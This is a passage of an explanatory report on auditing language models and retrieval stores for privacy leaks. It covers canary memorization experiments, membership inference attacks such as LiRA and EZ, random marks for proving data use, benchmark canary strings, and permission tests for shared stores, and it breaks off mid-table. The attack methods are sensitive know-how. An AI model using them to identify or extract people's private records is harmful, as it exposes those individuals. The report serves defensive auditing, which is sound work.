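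Language models can usually copy before fine-tuning. Two smaller models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, correctly copied all 256 new codes that Schwarzschild and colleagues gave them before fine-tuning. After training GPT-OSS-20B on messages with visible codes, the researchers replaced those codes with different ones. The model wrote the replacement every time, as a model that copies should.

Encoded codes fall between visible and hidden ones. One encoding was binary, so 2893 became 00101101001101. The input contained all the information, but neither small model could decode it before training. After 64 appearances, both gave the right answer for all 64 familiar binary codes and for none of 256 unfamiliar ones, so they had mostly memorized which string went with which code. When the researchers also hid the binary string, exposure was generally between the levels seen after training on visible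 codes and the higher levels seen after training on hidden ones.

The agency's data could contain both kinds of secret. Suppose the agency fine-tunes a model on pairs of requests and replies. If a manager's request mentions Ms Okafor, the model can copy her name into the reply. If the reply also grants her sixteen weeks of leave, but the request didn't mention a number, the model can't copy it, so the length of her leave is at more risk than her name. Canaries that always put the secret in the request would miss this risk.

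### Repetition and timing

When the input doesn't contain the code, exposure rises with the number of appearances, often suddenly. On the financial task, Qwen3-14B had a median exposure of 2.46 after 16 appearances and 13.29 after 32. After 64, it ranked every code first. The jump comes at different points in different models. On a task based on screenshots, InternVL3-8B, which reads images as well as text, reached maximum exposure after four appearances. An auditor who finds low exposure after 16 copies of a record in one model therefore can't assume the same for another model.

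Timing can matter as much as repetition. Schwarzschild and colleagues showed GPT-OSS-20B each canary eight times, within the first, middle or last fifth of training. They used either a constant learning rate or one that declined along a cosine curve. These are the median exposures:

| Learning rate | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Declining | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

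The last canaries seen in training leave the strongest trace when the learning rate is constant, probably because further training partly overwrites the earlier ones. If the rate declines, training hardly changes the weights by the time it reaches the last canaries.

The declining learning rate started at twice the constant one. If it fell to zero, its average over the first fifth was about 1.9 times the constant rate, and its average over the last fifth was about one fifteenth of it. In the middle fifth the two averages were equal, and the exposures were close too (8.74 and 8.16). This is consistent with the learning rate at the time of each appearance having a large effect. However, the two schedules had different peak rates, so this isn't a clean comparison of them.

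To test whether early canaries simply had more time to fade, image models that saw each canary twice were measured at about the same delay after its last appearance. The direction of the effect stayed the same under both schedules. The gap between the two appearances also mattered. With a declining rate, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had higher exposure when the gap was 125 training updates than when it was 16.

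An auditor also has to decide which version of the model to test, because a canary result from an early version may understate what the final version has memorized. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that memorization keeps growing well after the model's loss on held-out data has stopped improving. Memorization was greater with small datasets and high learning rates. Stopping training earlier removed much of it, but helped least with rare, hard-to-predict details in otherwise predictable text, such as a case number in a form letter.

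### Canaries that change each other's results

Testers often want to know how many copies of a record it takes before the model leaks it. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that testers can get badly misleading results if they save on training runs by planting some canaries four times, others 16 times and so on, all in the same run.

When every canary appeared four times in the training data, GPT-OSS-20B had a median exposure of 3.36. When other canaries appeared up to 64 times, the median for those that still appeared only four times rose to the ceiling of 13.29. A tester who used only the mixed run would conclude that four copies are enough to make a record rank first.

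The mixed runs also contained about seven times as many canary examples in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of one canary on another. A second experiment kept the total fixed. Qwen3-4B saw 64 main canaries eight times each, always in the same places, and another 64 canaries eight times each. The only change was whether the second group finished shortly before or shortly after the main group. Exposure was higher in 86% of the measurements when the second group finished first. The median increase was 4.77 bits, equivalent to cutting an attacker's guesses by a factor of about 27.

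Nobody has established why, but the earlier canaries may teach the model to fill a certain slot with a memorized code, which would make the next group easier to learn. Familiarity with the format alone doesn't seem to produce the effect. When the researchers replaced the second group with 512 different canaries that appeared once each, the main group's median exposure was 1.16, compared with 7.21 for the repeated group and 1.91 with no second group. That comparison comes from one training run.

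In image models, adding frequently repeated canaries generally raised the exposure of canaries that appeared once or twice, but did not change the number of codes the models wrote out.

### Does this contradict the leaks from hospital records?

Szep and colleagues recovered patients' names from a model whose training inputs contained the names but whose training outputs did not. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that visible codes leave almost no trace, because the studies trained and tested their models differently.

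| | Schwarzschild and colleagues, visible codes | Szep and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Secret in the training input | Yes | Yes |
| Secret in the training response | Yes | No, placeholders replaced detected names |
| Text that counts towards the loss | Response only | Not stated |
| Test | Ask for the response with the code hidden | Continue the document from just before the name |
| Measure | Rank of a random code | Number of correct names written |

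The third row is the most important. If the loss covers the input, the model has to predict each name from the words before it. When a name first appears, those words normally don't contain it, so the name is like a code that the researchers removed, even though anyone reading the whole document can see it. Later mentions are easier to predict because the model can copy the name from earlier in the document.

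Szep and colleagues used a training tool from Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the tool leaves the input out of the loss by default when the data consists of prompts and completions. With conversational data, it trains on the assistant's messages alone only if the builder chooses that setting. The hospital results could therefore come from training that counted the input in the loss or from training that left it out.

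Other experiments suggest that it matters whether the training loss covers users' messages or only the replies. In *A Study on the Extraction of Training Dataset from Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Vavekanand, Ruzimbaevich and Jumaniyozova (2025) invented 1,000 customers and put their credit card numbers only in the users' messages. The numbers were easier to extract when the loss covered both the messages and the replies. Similarly, in Furukawa and Oprea's poisoning experiments, fewer training questions leaked when the loss covered only the responses.

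The two results are compatible if Szep and colleagues' loss covered the inputs. If it didn't, the names must have affected the model less directly. The OpenAI experiments don't rule that out, because they tested for codes in the model's responses and didn't prompt it to continue a customer's message. The hospital evidence is also fairly weak, since the base model could already guess many of the names. Low exposure of visible codes therefore doesn't prove that names in an agency's inputs are safe.

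### What zero recoveries can prove

Suppose the agency plants 300 canaries, tries to extract each one and gets none. If each canary independently has a probability *p* of coming out, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994, or about 1%.

If the true recovery rate were 1%, a test with about 300 canaries would still recover none of them about one time in twenty. When a test recovers no canaries, the 95% upper bound on the recovery rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of canaries. The bound is about 4.6% for 64 canaries and 0.1% for 3,000.

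Even a bound of 1% may not be very reassuring. If it applied to 1,200 employees with one letter each, about twelve letters could leak. Trying each of 300 canaries 32 times makes the search more thorough, but the sample size is still 300, not 9,600.

The bound also covers only records like the canaries. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 to rewrite emails, with 64 canaries that appeared 64 times each. The models later recovered none of the 64 canaries when the codes were visible in the input, but all 64 when the codes were removed from it. An auditor who had planted only visible codes could correctly report an upper bound of 4.6% for that kind of record, even though the same training procedure leaked every record whose code was removed from the input.

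The bound is also specific to the extraction method, since a different prompt might recover a code that the first one missed. Exposure can give some warning of this. InternVL3-8B wrote out none of its binary-trained codes when the researchers hid the binary text, yet after 16 appearances its median exposure was the highest possible with the 20,000 candidates they compared. Zero recoveries would be much more reassuring with an exposure near 1. Mitchell and colleagues call low measured leakage a necessary but often insufficient condition for considering a model private, and also recommend formal protection such as differential privacy.

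Interactions between canaries weaken the bound further, because the formula treats the 300 canaries as independent trials. In an extreme case, one in ten orderings of the training data might make the model reveal every canary, while the rest make it reveal none. The average recovery rate would be 10%, but nine in ten audits would recover none of the 300. Each training run would then count as a single trial, however many canaries it contained. Three runs without a recovery would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 63% of orderings make the model reveal the canaries. Bringing that bound below 10% would take 29 such runs.

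Real interactions are probably less extreme, but the auditor can't estimate their strength from a test with no recoveries. Planting the canaries in the model that the agency will use removes the uncertainty about other runs. The real letters can still behave differently from the canaries, because they have different neighbours in the training data. The test could overestimate or underestimate the letters' exposure, since other canaries raised exposure in some of the experiments and lowered it in others.

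### Which variations to run

A single canary test can't show whether its result depends on these choices, so the auditor has to change them and test again. The most useful variations are:

1. **The training input.** Use canaries that hide the secret wherever real responses add new information, and visible ones wherever they repeat the request. The loss should cover the same text as in the real system.
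2. **The test input.** Query the finished model with the secret present, hidden and replaced by another. This separates copying from recall and needs no further training.
3. **The number of copies.** Include the largest number of records that one person is likely to have. Use a separate run for each number.
4. **The timing.** Spread the canaries through the training data, then try them early and late, with the learning-rate schedule of the real system.
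5. **The other canaries.** Test a small group alone, then the same group in the same positions with more canaries around it.
6. **The random seed.** Repeat each set-up with a different seed and a different order of examples.

With two kinds of training input, three numbers of copies, three timings, two sets of companions and three seeds, the agency would need 108 runs to test every combination. At four hours each, the time that Mitchell and colleagues needed for a 12-billion-parameter model, that is 18 days of computing. If the agency starts from the set-up closest to its real data and changes one thing at a time, it needs 21 runs, or three and a half days. It could miss combinations that are worse than any single change, so it makes sense to add a few runs that combine the changes that raised exposure most.

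Schwarzschild and colleagues also ask auditors to report the learning-rate schedule, the number of training updates, the placement and spacing of the canaries, and the delay before the test. They don't claim that their numbers predict the risk to real private records, since random codes may behave differently from facts about a person. An auditor can reduce this difference by writing some canaries as ordinary sentences about an invented employee's leave, with the secret in the details.

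## Can a test show whether a particular real record was in the training data?

Canaries are invented letters used to test a training process. They can't show whether Ms Okafor's real letter was in the fine-tuning data, because nobody planted it or set aside a matching control. She may have good reason to ask if, for instance, a contractor built the model from old personnel files and kept no list of which ones it used. Membership inference is an attempt to infer from the model's behaviour whether her letter was used.

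In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise how a classifier's predictions differ between inputs it was trained on and inputs it wasn't. They used this method on classifiers that they had trained through commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, and the fact that someone is in such a dataset is itself sensitive.

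### Three ways to test a record

The simplest test computes the language model's loss on the record and classifies the record as training data if the loss is below a threshold. This produces many false alarms because some texts, such as standard leave letters, are easy for any model to predict.

Comparing the loss with a reference model's, usually the same model before fine-tuning, corrects for this. Mitchell and colleagues make the same comparison when they score canaries.

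But training on other letters also lowers the loss on a letter the model has never seen, and a single comparison can't show by how much. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, estimates this by training many similar models, some with the record and some without. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, describe the steps. The tester collects the record's losses from both groups of models, fits a curve to each group, and computes

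Λ = *p*_in(*s*) / *p*_out(*s*),

where *s* is the loss that the model under test gives the record. Suppose the losses follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.2, centred on 1.6 for models trained with the letter and 2.0 for models trained without it. A loss of 1.7 is then about 2.7 times as likely if the letter was in the training data.

If the contractor used only 1% of the agency's letters, a ratio of 2.7 raises the probability that this letter was used from 1% to about 2.7%, not to 73%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the share of LiRA's positive results that are correct falls well below its near-perfect published levels when few of the tested records were in the training data and developers have taken ordinary steps against overfitting. The scores still rank records usefully, so an auditor can use them to decide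 which records to examine first.

### Early successes that came from the dates

To test these attacks on language models, researchers needed texts they knew were in the training data and texts they knew were not. Many chose them by date. In WikiMIA, an early benchmark, the members are Wikipedia texts from before 2017 and the non-members are from 2023 or later. Anyone can tell from an article about a balloon sighted in February 2023 that it wasn't in an older model's training data. The model's loss on the article will also be high because the event happened after the model was trained. An attack based on loss can therefore separate the two groups even if the model has retained nothing about any individual article.

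Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built "blind" classifiers that used only the texts, without querying a model. These classifiers beat the best membership attacks on eight published evaluation datasets. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that when members and non-members came from the same sources, the attacks often did barely better than guessing.

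Later benchmarks control for such differences. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. It matches members and non-members on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. It excludes any non-member if 20% or more of its sequences of 13 word pieces appear in the training data. It reports results as AUC, the chance that a test scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A blind classifier that counted words scored 0.50.

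The best of their 18 attacks averaged an AUC of 0.68. It was one of the simplest, a loss test that adjusts for how much a file-compression program can shrink the text. Curated mathematics problems raised the average considerably because they were much easier to detect than other texts. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42, enough to make a useless test look excellent.

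### Why one record leaves little trace in pretraining

These low scores could mean that the attacks were weak or that there was little evidence of membership to find. Hayes and colleagues tried to find out which by running LiRA at a scale too expensive for most researchers. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 50 million web texts, and generally used 128 reference models for each attack.

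When models were trained on a single pass through a typical amount of data, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. The attack worked better when models saw the same data more than once. The AUC was 0.744 for a model trained on two passes through half the data and 0.620 for one trained on a single pass through all of it, although both processed the same number of tokens. Ten passes raised the AUC for another model from 0.573 to 0.797.

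These models are small by current standards, and nobody has repeated the experiment on a commercial-size model. The results still suggest that one text among millions, seen once, usually changes a model too little for even a resource-intensive test to detect.

### Why fine-tuned models are easier to test

A fine-tuning set may contain only a few thousand records, and training often repeats each one several times. The tester can also usually get the model from before fine-tuning, which is an almost ideal reference because the two models differ only in the fine-tuning. To test a pretrained model, the tester would have to train a comparable reference model from scratch.

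Averaging the change in loss over a whole letter still loses much of this advantage. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on 10,000 educational texts. Fine-tuning lowered the loss by an average of 0.393 per token on texts in the training set and 0.331 on similar texts outside it. The largest drops were on specialist terms that appeared throughout the collection, so they gave no evidence of whether the model had seen a given text. In the agency's letters, such drops would be on its standard phrases.

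Chen and colleagues therefore slide short windows along the text. Each window counts as one vote on whether the fine-tuned model has improved there, so a huge improvement on a stock phrase can't outweigh everything else. Across eleven datasets, the method caught 14.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier attack.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, look only at tokens that the fine-tuned model still gets wrong. Suppose training on Ms Okafor's letter raises the probability of her name from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand. The model will still guess another name, but this tenfold rise is unlikely if it never saw the letter. A word that the model already predicts correctly has much less room to improve. Their score is

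EZ = *P* / *N*,

where *P* adds up all the increases in log-probability at the wrongly predicted tokens and *N* adds up all the decreases. If four such tokens in one letter change by +0.8, +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, the score is 1.6 / 0.2 = 8. Changes of +0.6, +0.2, −0.5 and −0.3 give a score of 1, which is what a tester might see for a letter outside the training set.

The choice of test makes a large difference. On a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on news articles, with a false positive rate of 1%, the loss threshold caught 5.5% of the members, so an auditor who used only that test would have reported that the model was fairly safe. Simple comparison with the original model caught 14.7%, the best earlier attack caught 31.4%, and EZ caught 82.6%.

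The method of fine-tuning matters just as much. These are the shares of members that EZ caught on the same news articles, at two false positive rates:

| Model | All weights trained: 1% | All weights trained: 0.1% | LoRA: 1% | LoRA: 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 33.1% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 96.1% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 98.1% | 17.6% | 4.3% |

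For the fully trained Llama-2, the test found nearly every member while wrongly flagging one non-member in a thousand. LoRA left much less to detect, but the protection varies with the data. On a different news collection, the same test identified 46.7% of the members in a LoRA-trained Llama-2. An agency can't treat LoRA as a privacy guarantee, because Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA configuration, and Mitchell and colleagues could perfectly identify their strangest canaries in a LoRA-trained model.

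Fine-tuning on a very large dataset is closer to pretraining. For *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) trained an open model with 7 billion parameters in three further stages: 2.15 million questions with answers, 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning on 170,000 prompts. The best of 13 detection methods had an average AUC of 0.558. It averaged about 0.66 on data from the question-and-answer stage and did little better than guessing on data from the other two stages. Zhang, Liu and Wei didn't test EZ or the window method, so better attacks may find more. But a result from 10,000 documents and three passes doesn't carry over to a developer who trains on millions.

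### What an average hides

A test can have an AUC close to 0.5 and still identify a few records with near certainty, just as an attacker who is always right about 2% of a store and guesses on the rest wins only 51% of coin games. Tests with the same high AUC can also differ widely. Two of the results that Ilić and colleagues report have an AUC of 0.961, but at a false positive rate of 1%, one test identifies 14.7% of members and the other identifies 46.7%. The people whose records are identified are exposed whatever the AUC, so an audit should report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

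Even that rate doesn't show how reliable the result is for one record. Hayes and colleagues trained the same model 127 times on the same data, changing only the random seed that set the order of the texts. The AUC was steady at about 0.75, but at a false positive rate of 2%, the results for about 18% of the members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips across the 127 versions. An outsider has only one version to test, so if the test classifies Ms Okafor's letter as a member, the outsider can't tell whether another training run would have given the opposite result.

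Part of the reason is probably that models retain less of what they were trained on earlier. Hayes and colleagues found that texts were easier to identify if they were used late in training, were longer or contained unusual words. Length had the opposite effect for Ilić and colleagues, whose test tended to miss long members and wrongly flag short non-members. The non-members it wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. Ilić and colleagues advise caution with very short or very long records, which would include many of the notes in a personnel file.

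### Can membership inference prove that a model used a record?

Suppose Ms Okafor accuses the contractor of training on her letter, citing the model's suspiciously low loss on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this evidence can't be convincing without a known false positive rate, which is the chance that a model trained without her letter would look just as suspicious. To measure that rate, she would need to retrain the model without the letter many times, which she can't do unless she has the rest of the data and the training procedure.

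She could run the test on letters the contractor certainly didn't have, such as ones written later. These may differ from her letter in date, style or subject, the same flaw that made the early benchmarks unreliable. She could instead use unpublished drafts of her letter, but the final version differs from the drafts, and other people may have quoted it.

Zhang, Das and colleagues illustrate the effect of quotation with Harry Potter. In their example, J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on the web without the books would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version of the text, because its training data includes encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about him. The test would wrongly indicate that the model was trained on the novels, even if the developer had removed every page of them.

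Similar records cause the same difficulty. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag close neighbours of a training record as members of the training set. They conclude that the attacks can find a group of similar records that a model has memorized but can't reliably identify which of them it trained on. In a collection of form letters, almost every letter has close neighbours, so the contractor could plausibly reply that the model had learned from somebody else's letter.

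This argument is strongest against tests run by outsiders. If the agency trains the model itself and holds back a random sample of letters, it can measure the false positive rate directly. But the agency already has a list of the letters it used, so the test is useful to it for learning how easily somebody else could identify them.

### Random marks supply the missing rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues also offer a solution. Before releasing a document, its owner picks a mark at random from a set 𝒳 of equally likely candidates and adds it to the text. Later, the owner ranks all the candidates by the loss the model gives them and claims use only if the true mark is among the top *k*. For any model that never saw the mark, exactly *k* candidates occupy the top *k* places (ignoring ties), and a randomly chosen one is no more likely than any other to be there. So

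false positive rate ≤ *k* / |𝒳|.

If the agency had put a random four-digit number in its files before the contractor received them, and the model ranked that number in the top ten of the 10,000 possibilities, the chance of a false accusation would be at most 0.1%. The agency wouldn't need to know anything about the training data or procedure. But the number would have to be truly random and stay out of anything else the contractor was allowed to use, such as an email, because the model could have learned it there.

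*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) introduces marks that leave the visible text unchanged and can be tested without access to the model's probabilities. Each mark is a sequence of invisible characters, split into a cue and a reply that go into alternate sections of a document. To test a model, the document's owner submits a section containing the cue and checks whether the model produces the reply. The owner then repeats the test with unused marks.

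They fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters on blog posts, poems and news articles. Each training set had 1,000 documents, and 40 of them (4%) carried the mark, except in one of the six combinations, where 60 did. The test detected 29 of 30 marks (96.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 83% to almost 100%) and had no false positives. None of the 99 unused marks produced a reply in more than 100,000 attempts. The test only guarantees a false positive rate of at most 1%, because it ranks one true mark against 99 unused ones.

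Li, Eichler and colleagues estimated the chance of missing a mark by treating each section of a document as an independent trial. For that model and the news articles, the estimate is about one in 10²⁵, yet one of the five marks never produced a reply. The sections evidently succeed or fail together, so an owner who finds no trace of a mark can't use such a tiny probability to conclude that nobody used the documents.

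The method also needs dozens of marked documents. With 30 marked blog posts instead of 60, one of the models gave the reply to only 6% of the prompts. The method might suit an agency that wants to know whether a contractor used its whole archive, but it can't settle a dispute over a single letter. A developer can remove the marks by filtering out invisible characters or paraphrasing the text. Li, Eichler and colleagues tested only fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. They also warn that changing the bytes of official electronic documents may be unacceptable.

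### When a test finds no evidence

A negative result may mean that the developer didn't use the records or that the test was too weak to tell. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, calculate how much use a test could have detected. They consider an auditor who averages a membership score over *m* records, some unknown fraction of which the developer used. Let *e* be the gap between the average scores of used and unused records, measured in standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detection with a 5% false positive rate, the fraction must be at least roughly

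2.49 / (*e* × √*m*).

With 1,200 letters and a gap of 0.2, this comes to 36%. If the contractor had used only 200 of them, the audit would probably find nothing. If there were only 100 letters in total, the figure would exceed 100%, so the audit would have less than an 80% chance of detecting their use even if the contractor had used them all. In practice, the formula proved unreliable at the small sample sizes it often produces, and Shihab and colleagues get better results by simulating the planned test in advance. They also require a check that a blind classifier cannot separate the comparison groups before anyone interprets the result.

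Audits that skip these checks can both report training that didn't happen and miss training that did. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki and colleagues, 2026) examined tests for whether a developer had trained on a whole set of benchmark questions. One method gave false positives when the comparison questions came from a different distribution, and another had too little statistical power for sets as small as a typical benchmark. According to Shihab and colleagues, only 201 of the 335 audit outcomes in this study of 25 models were correct.

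### Exclusion strings

The best-known canary string, a marker used to ask developers to leave a text out of their training data, comes from BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of language-model tests. Other benchmarks have copied or extended it, and people also add it to articles that discuss test questions. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, an online forum post, lists five models that have reproduced it: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

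If a model recites the string without a web search and without seeing it in the prompt, the string was almost certainly in its training data, since nobody could guess it. This also shows that the developer didn't remove every document containing the string. It doesn't show that the model trained on the test questions, because the string could have come from a blog post about evaluation. The same problem arises with Harry Potter's name, because a model can learn about a public text from copies and discussions of it.

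According to the post, Google chooses not to filter by the string. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google searches for the benchmark questions themselves, whether or not the string is present, and considered this the stronger protection. The post's author would prefer developers to use both methods, because a search for known questions can miss a benchmark that nobody thought to include.

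A model's failure to recite the string proves even less, because the developer may have deleted the string and kept the questions, or the model may have seen the string too rarely to memorize it.

### Used, detectable and extractable

People often treat evidence for one of the following claims as evidence for another.

| Claim | Good evidence for it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer used the record | A reliable list of the training data, or a randomly chosen mark that the model recognises | Whether anyone can detect or read the record through the model |
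| A test can detect the record | A high score on a test with a known false positive rate | Whether the model will ever write the record |
| An attacker can extract the record | The model writes it, and a model trained without it does not | Whether the text came from this file or from a copy elsewhere |

Hayes and colleagues found that a model can be very unlikely to reproduce a text even when a test can detect that the text was in its training data. They took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members, and 713 of them were. They supplied the first 50 tokens of each text and computed the probability that the model would continue with the next 50. The highest probability was about 0.7%, and for most of the texts it was below one in 10⁴³.

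A small change spread over many tokens can produce this pattern. Suppose training raises the probability of each token in a 50-token passage from 13% to 14%. The log-probability of the whole passage rises by 50 × ln(14/13), or 3.7, which a sensitive test might detect. But the chance that the model generates the passage is still 0.14⁵⁰, or about two in 10⁴³.

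## How can a retrieval store be tested for leakage?

A retrieval store is easier to test than a model's weights because testing it requires no retraining. The agency can add an invented letter, ask the assistant about it, remove it and ask again. It can also read the prompt to see which chunks the model received.

### Planting a fact in each permission group

The basic test checks permissions. The tester writes one document for each group of readers, such as personnel, legal and each regional office, and includes in each a fact that appears nowhere else. For personnel, the document could be a letter granting an invented employee, Ines Halvorsen, 37 days of leave under case code 4816. The tester then asks about each fact from accounts inside and outside the group.

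*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a test like this on a store that AI agents share. In each of four groups of six agents, one agent stored two secrets, one for the whole group and one for itself. All 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets. If no agent had wider access than that, 28 of the 192 searches should have succeeded (24 for group secrets and 4 for private ones) and the other 164 should have found nothing.

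The test includes permitted searches because a store with a broken search function leaks nothing, and would get a perfect score if it were tested only with accounts that lack access to the secrets. The test therefore records a "miss" whenever an agent fails to find a secret it was allowed to see.

Each secret had distinctive wording and a unique marker in its metadata, so the agents had something to search for and the testers had something to match exactly. *ContextLeak* (2025), an audit of private examples placed in a model's prompt, uses 64 random hexadecimal digits, false statements, and strings of 16 rare word fragments as markers. Random digits are easy to find in a log but are lost when the model paraphrases. False statements can survive paraphrasing, so it makes sense to plant both.

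The planted documents should also resemble documents that the forbidden accounts can read. Otherwise the retriever may fail to return them for reasons unrelated to permissions. *Securing the Agent* (2026) uses invented finance, engineering and legal departments with 100 documents each and some overlap in subject. It tests systems with and without an access gate, using 300 questions from users entitled to the answer and 300 from users in the wrong department. Testers can use the same comparison to check their questions. If the questions don't retrieve the planted chunks with the gate off, the absence of leaks with the gate on is very little evidence that the gate works.

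Even a test with many queries can miss rare leaks. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG protections, cites a test by Budigi and Sirigiri in which the database itself enforced permissions on each row. Leakage between customers fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. At a rate of 0.2%, a tester would expect two leaks in 1,000 queries, but would see none about 13.5% of the time even if the protection had no effect. The case for this protection therefore rests on how it works rather than on the test result.

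Permission errors also tend to cluster. A folder with the wrong settings may leak every time someone asks about it, but questions about other folders won't reveal the leak. After testing each group once, the agency will usually learn more by planting a fact in another kind of source (a shared mailbox, a scanned file, an old site) than by rewording the same question.

### Finding where the fault lies

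The tester should record the chunks in the final prompt as well as the answer. Together they narrow down the cause of a failure.

| Account | Planted chunk in the prompt | Fact in the answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Yes | Yes | Working as intended |
| Permitted | No | No | The search missed the chunk, or the permissions are too strict |
| Permitted | Yes | No | The model overlooked the fact or declined to give it |
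| Forbidden | No | No | No leak on this question |
| Forbidden | Yes | No | The permission filter failed, and the model happened not to repeat the fact |
| Forbidden | Yes | Yes | The permission filter failed, and the fact got out |
| Forbidden | No | Yes | The fact came by another route, such as a saved answer, an earlier conversation or the model's weights |

A tester who read only the answers would pass the system in the fifth row, although a differently worded question might well make it reveal the code. *Securing the Agent* therefore counts a leak whenever the system retrieves a forbidden chunk, whatever the model writes.

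The last row needs a control. *AgentSecBench* (2026) assigns a canary to a group that the user can't access and runs a paired version of the task without the canary. If the assistant gives Ms Halvorsen's code only when her letter is in the store, the store is the source. If it also gives the code when the letter is absent, the tester should look for another copy.

When the filter has failed, the tester can look for the fault by comparing a file's original permissions with the copy in the index. In the pipeline that Microsoft (2026) describes, the index holds a copy of each SharePoint file's list of permitted people and groups. If the list is right on the original file but wrong in the index, the fault is at intake. If both lists are right, the search is probably either not applying the permissions or using the wrong identity for the user.

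Some faults appear only after a change or when questions are asked in a certain order. The tester can remove an account from the personnel group and ask again at once, then repeat the question after the next synchronisation. The tester should make the same two checks after deleting the letter. To test saved answers, the tester should ask a question from a permitted account and then send exactly the same question from a forbidden one. The tester should also search the logs separately for the planted code. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) reports a separate rate for leakage through shared logs.

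Testers can easily forget answers that go to several people. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) gives the example of Bob emailing Alice with a copy to Charlie. If an assistant drafts the email, all three need permission to read whatever it retrieves. Letting Bob and Alice see the planted letter, but not Charlie, tests whether the system checks only the permissions of the person typing.

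### Testing for a document from outside

A permission test requires control of the store. Someone who has only the chat window and a copy of a document can use membership inference to find out whether the store holds that document. The agency can try this on its own assistant to learn what an outsider could discover and to check that a deleted record is gone. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a similar audit to detect improper use of personal data in RAG systems.

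The simplest tests are to ask the assistant directly whether a passage is in its context, or to have it fill in words removed from a document. Filters often catch these requests because they are conspicuous. A later approach uses ordinary yes-or-no questions about the document, but each answer reveals so little that the test needs about 30 questions.

Guan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *E-MIA*, set the assistant an exam. A language model reads the document and writes 28 questions about details that are hard to guess, such as dates, names, definitions and conditions. Seven are fill-in-the-blank, seven have one correct option, seven have two, and seven are true or false. The score is a weighted sum of the share of correct answers in each group:

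score = 31.2 × blanks + 21.4 × single choice + 30.0 × multiple choice + 17.4 × true/false.

Suppose the assistant gets 6, 6, 5 and 7 of the seven right. It scores 84, well above the threshold of 62.2, so the tester concludes that the document is in the store. An assistant that was guessing might get 0, 2, 1 and 4 right, for a score of 20.

Guan and colleagues tested this on three collections of scientific and medical papers with four language models. They put 60% of each collection in the store, kept the rest out, and tested 1,000 documents from each group. Accuracy ranged from 97.7% to 99.9%. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the exam detected 81.7% to 99.8% of the stored documents, while none of the earlier tests they tried detected more than 50.5%. That false positive rate is only five documents out of 1,000, so the exact figures are a little uncertain.

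Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, need fewer questions because they ask broader ones. Each question begins with a short summary of the document, which helps the retriever find it. They then split the answer into separate claims and use a second model to judge whether the document entails each claim, meaning that the claim follows from it. For example, a document saying that patients took 500 mg twice daily entails "the dosage was 1 g per day", though the two share few words. A test based on similarity could miss that match, and could also wrongly count as a match an answer that is on the right topic but contains nothing from the document.

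An answer scores +1 if the document entails at least one of its claims and −1 if the assistant says it doesn't know. The final score is the average across answers, so four supported answers and one "I don't know" give (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6.

Across three collections and four models, the AUC ranged from 0.757 to 0.991, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 96.7%. The title slightly overstates the result, because five questions were enough for some systems but not for others. Both studies used the same three collections and had two models in common, which allows a rough comparison of the share of stored documents correctly identified at a false positive rate of 1%.

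| Collection | Model | Exam, 28 questions | Entailment, 5 questions |
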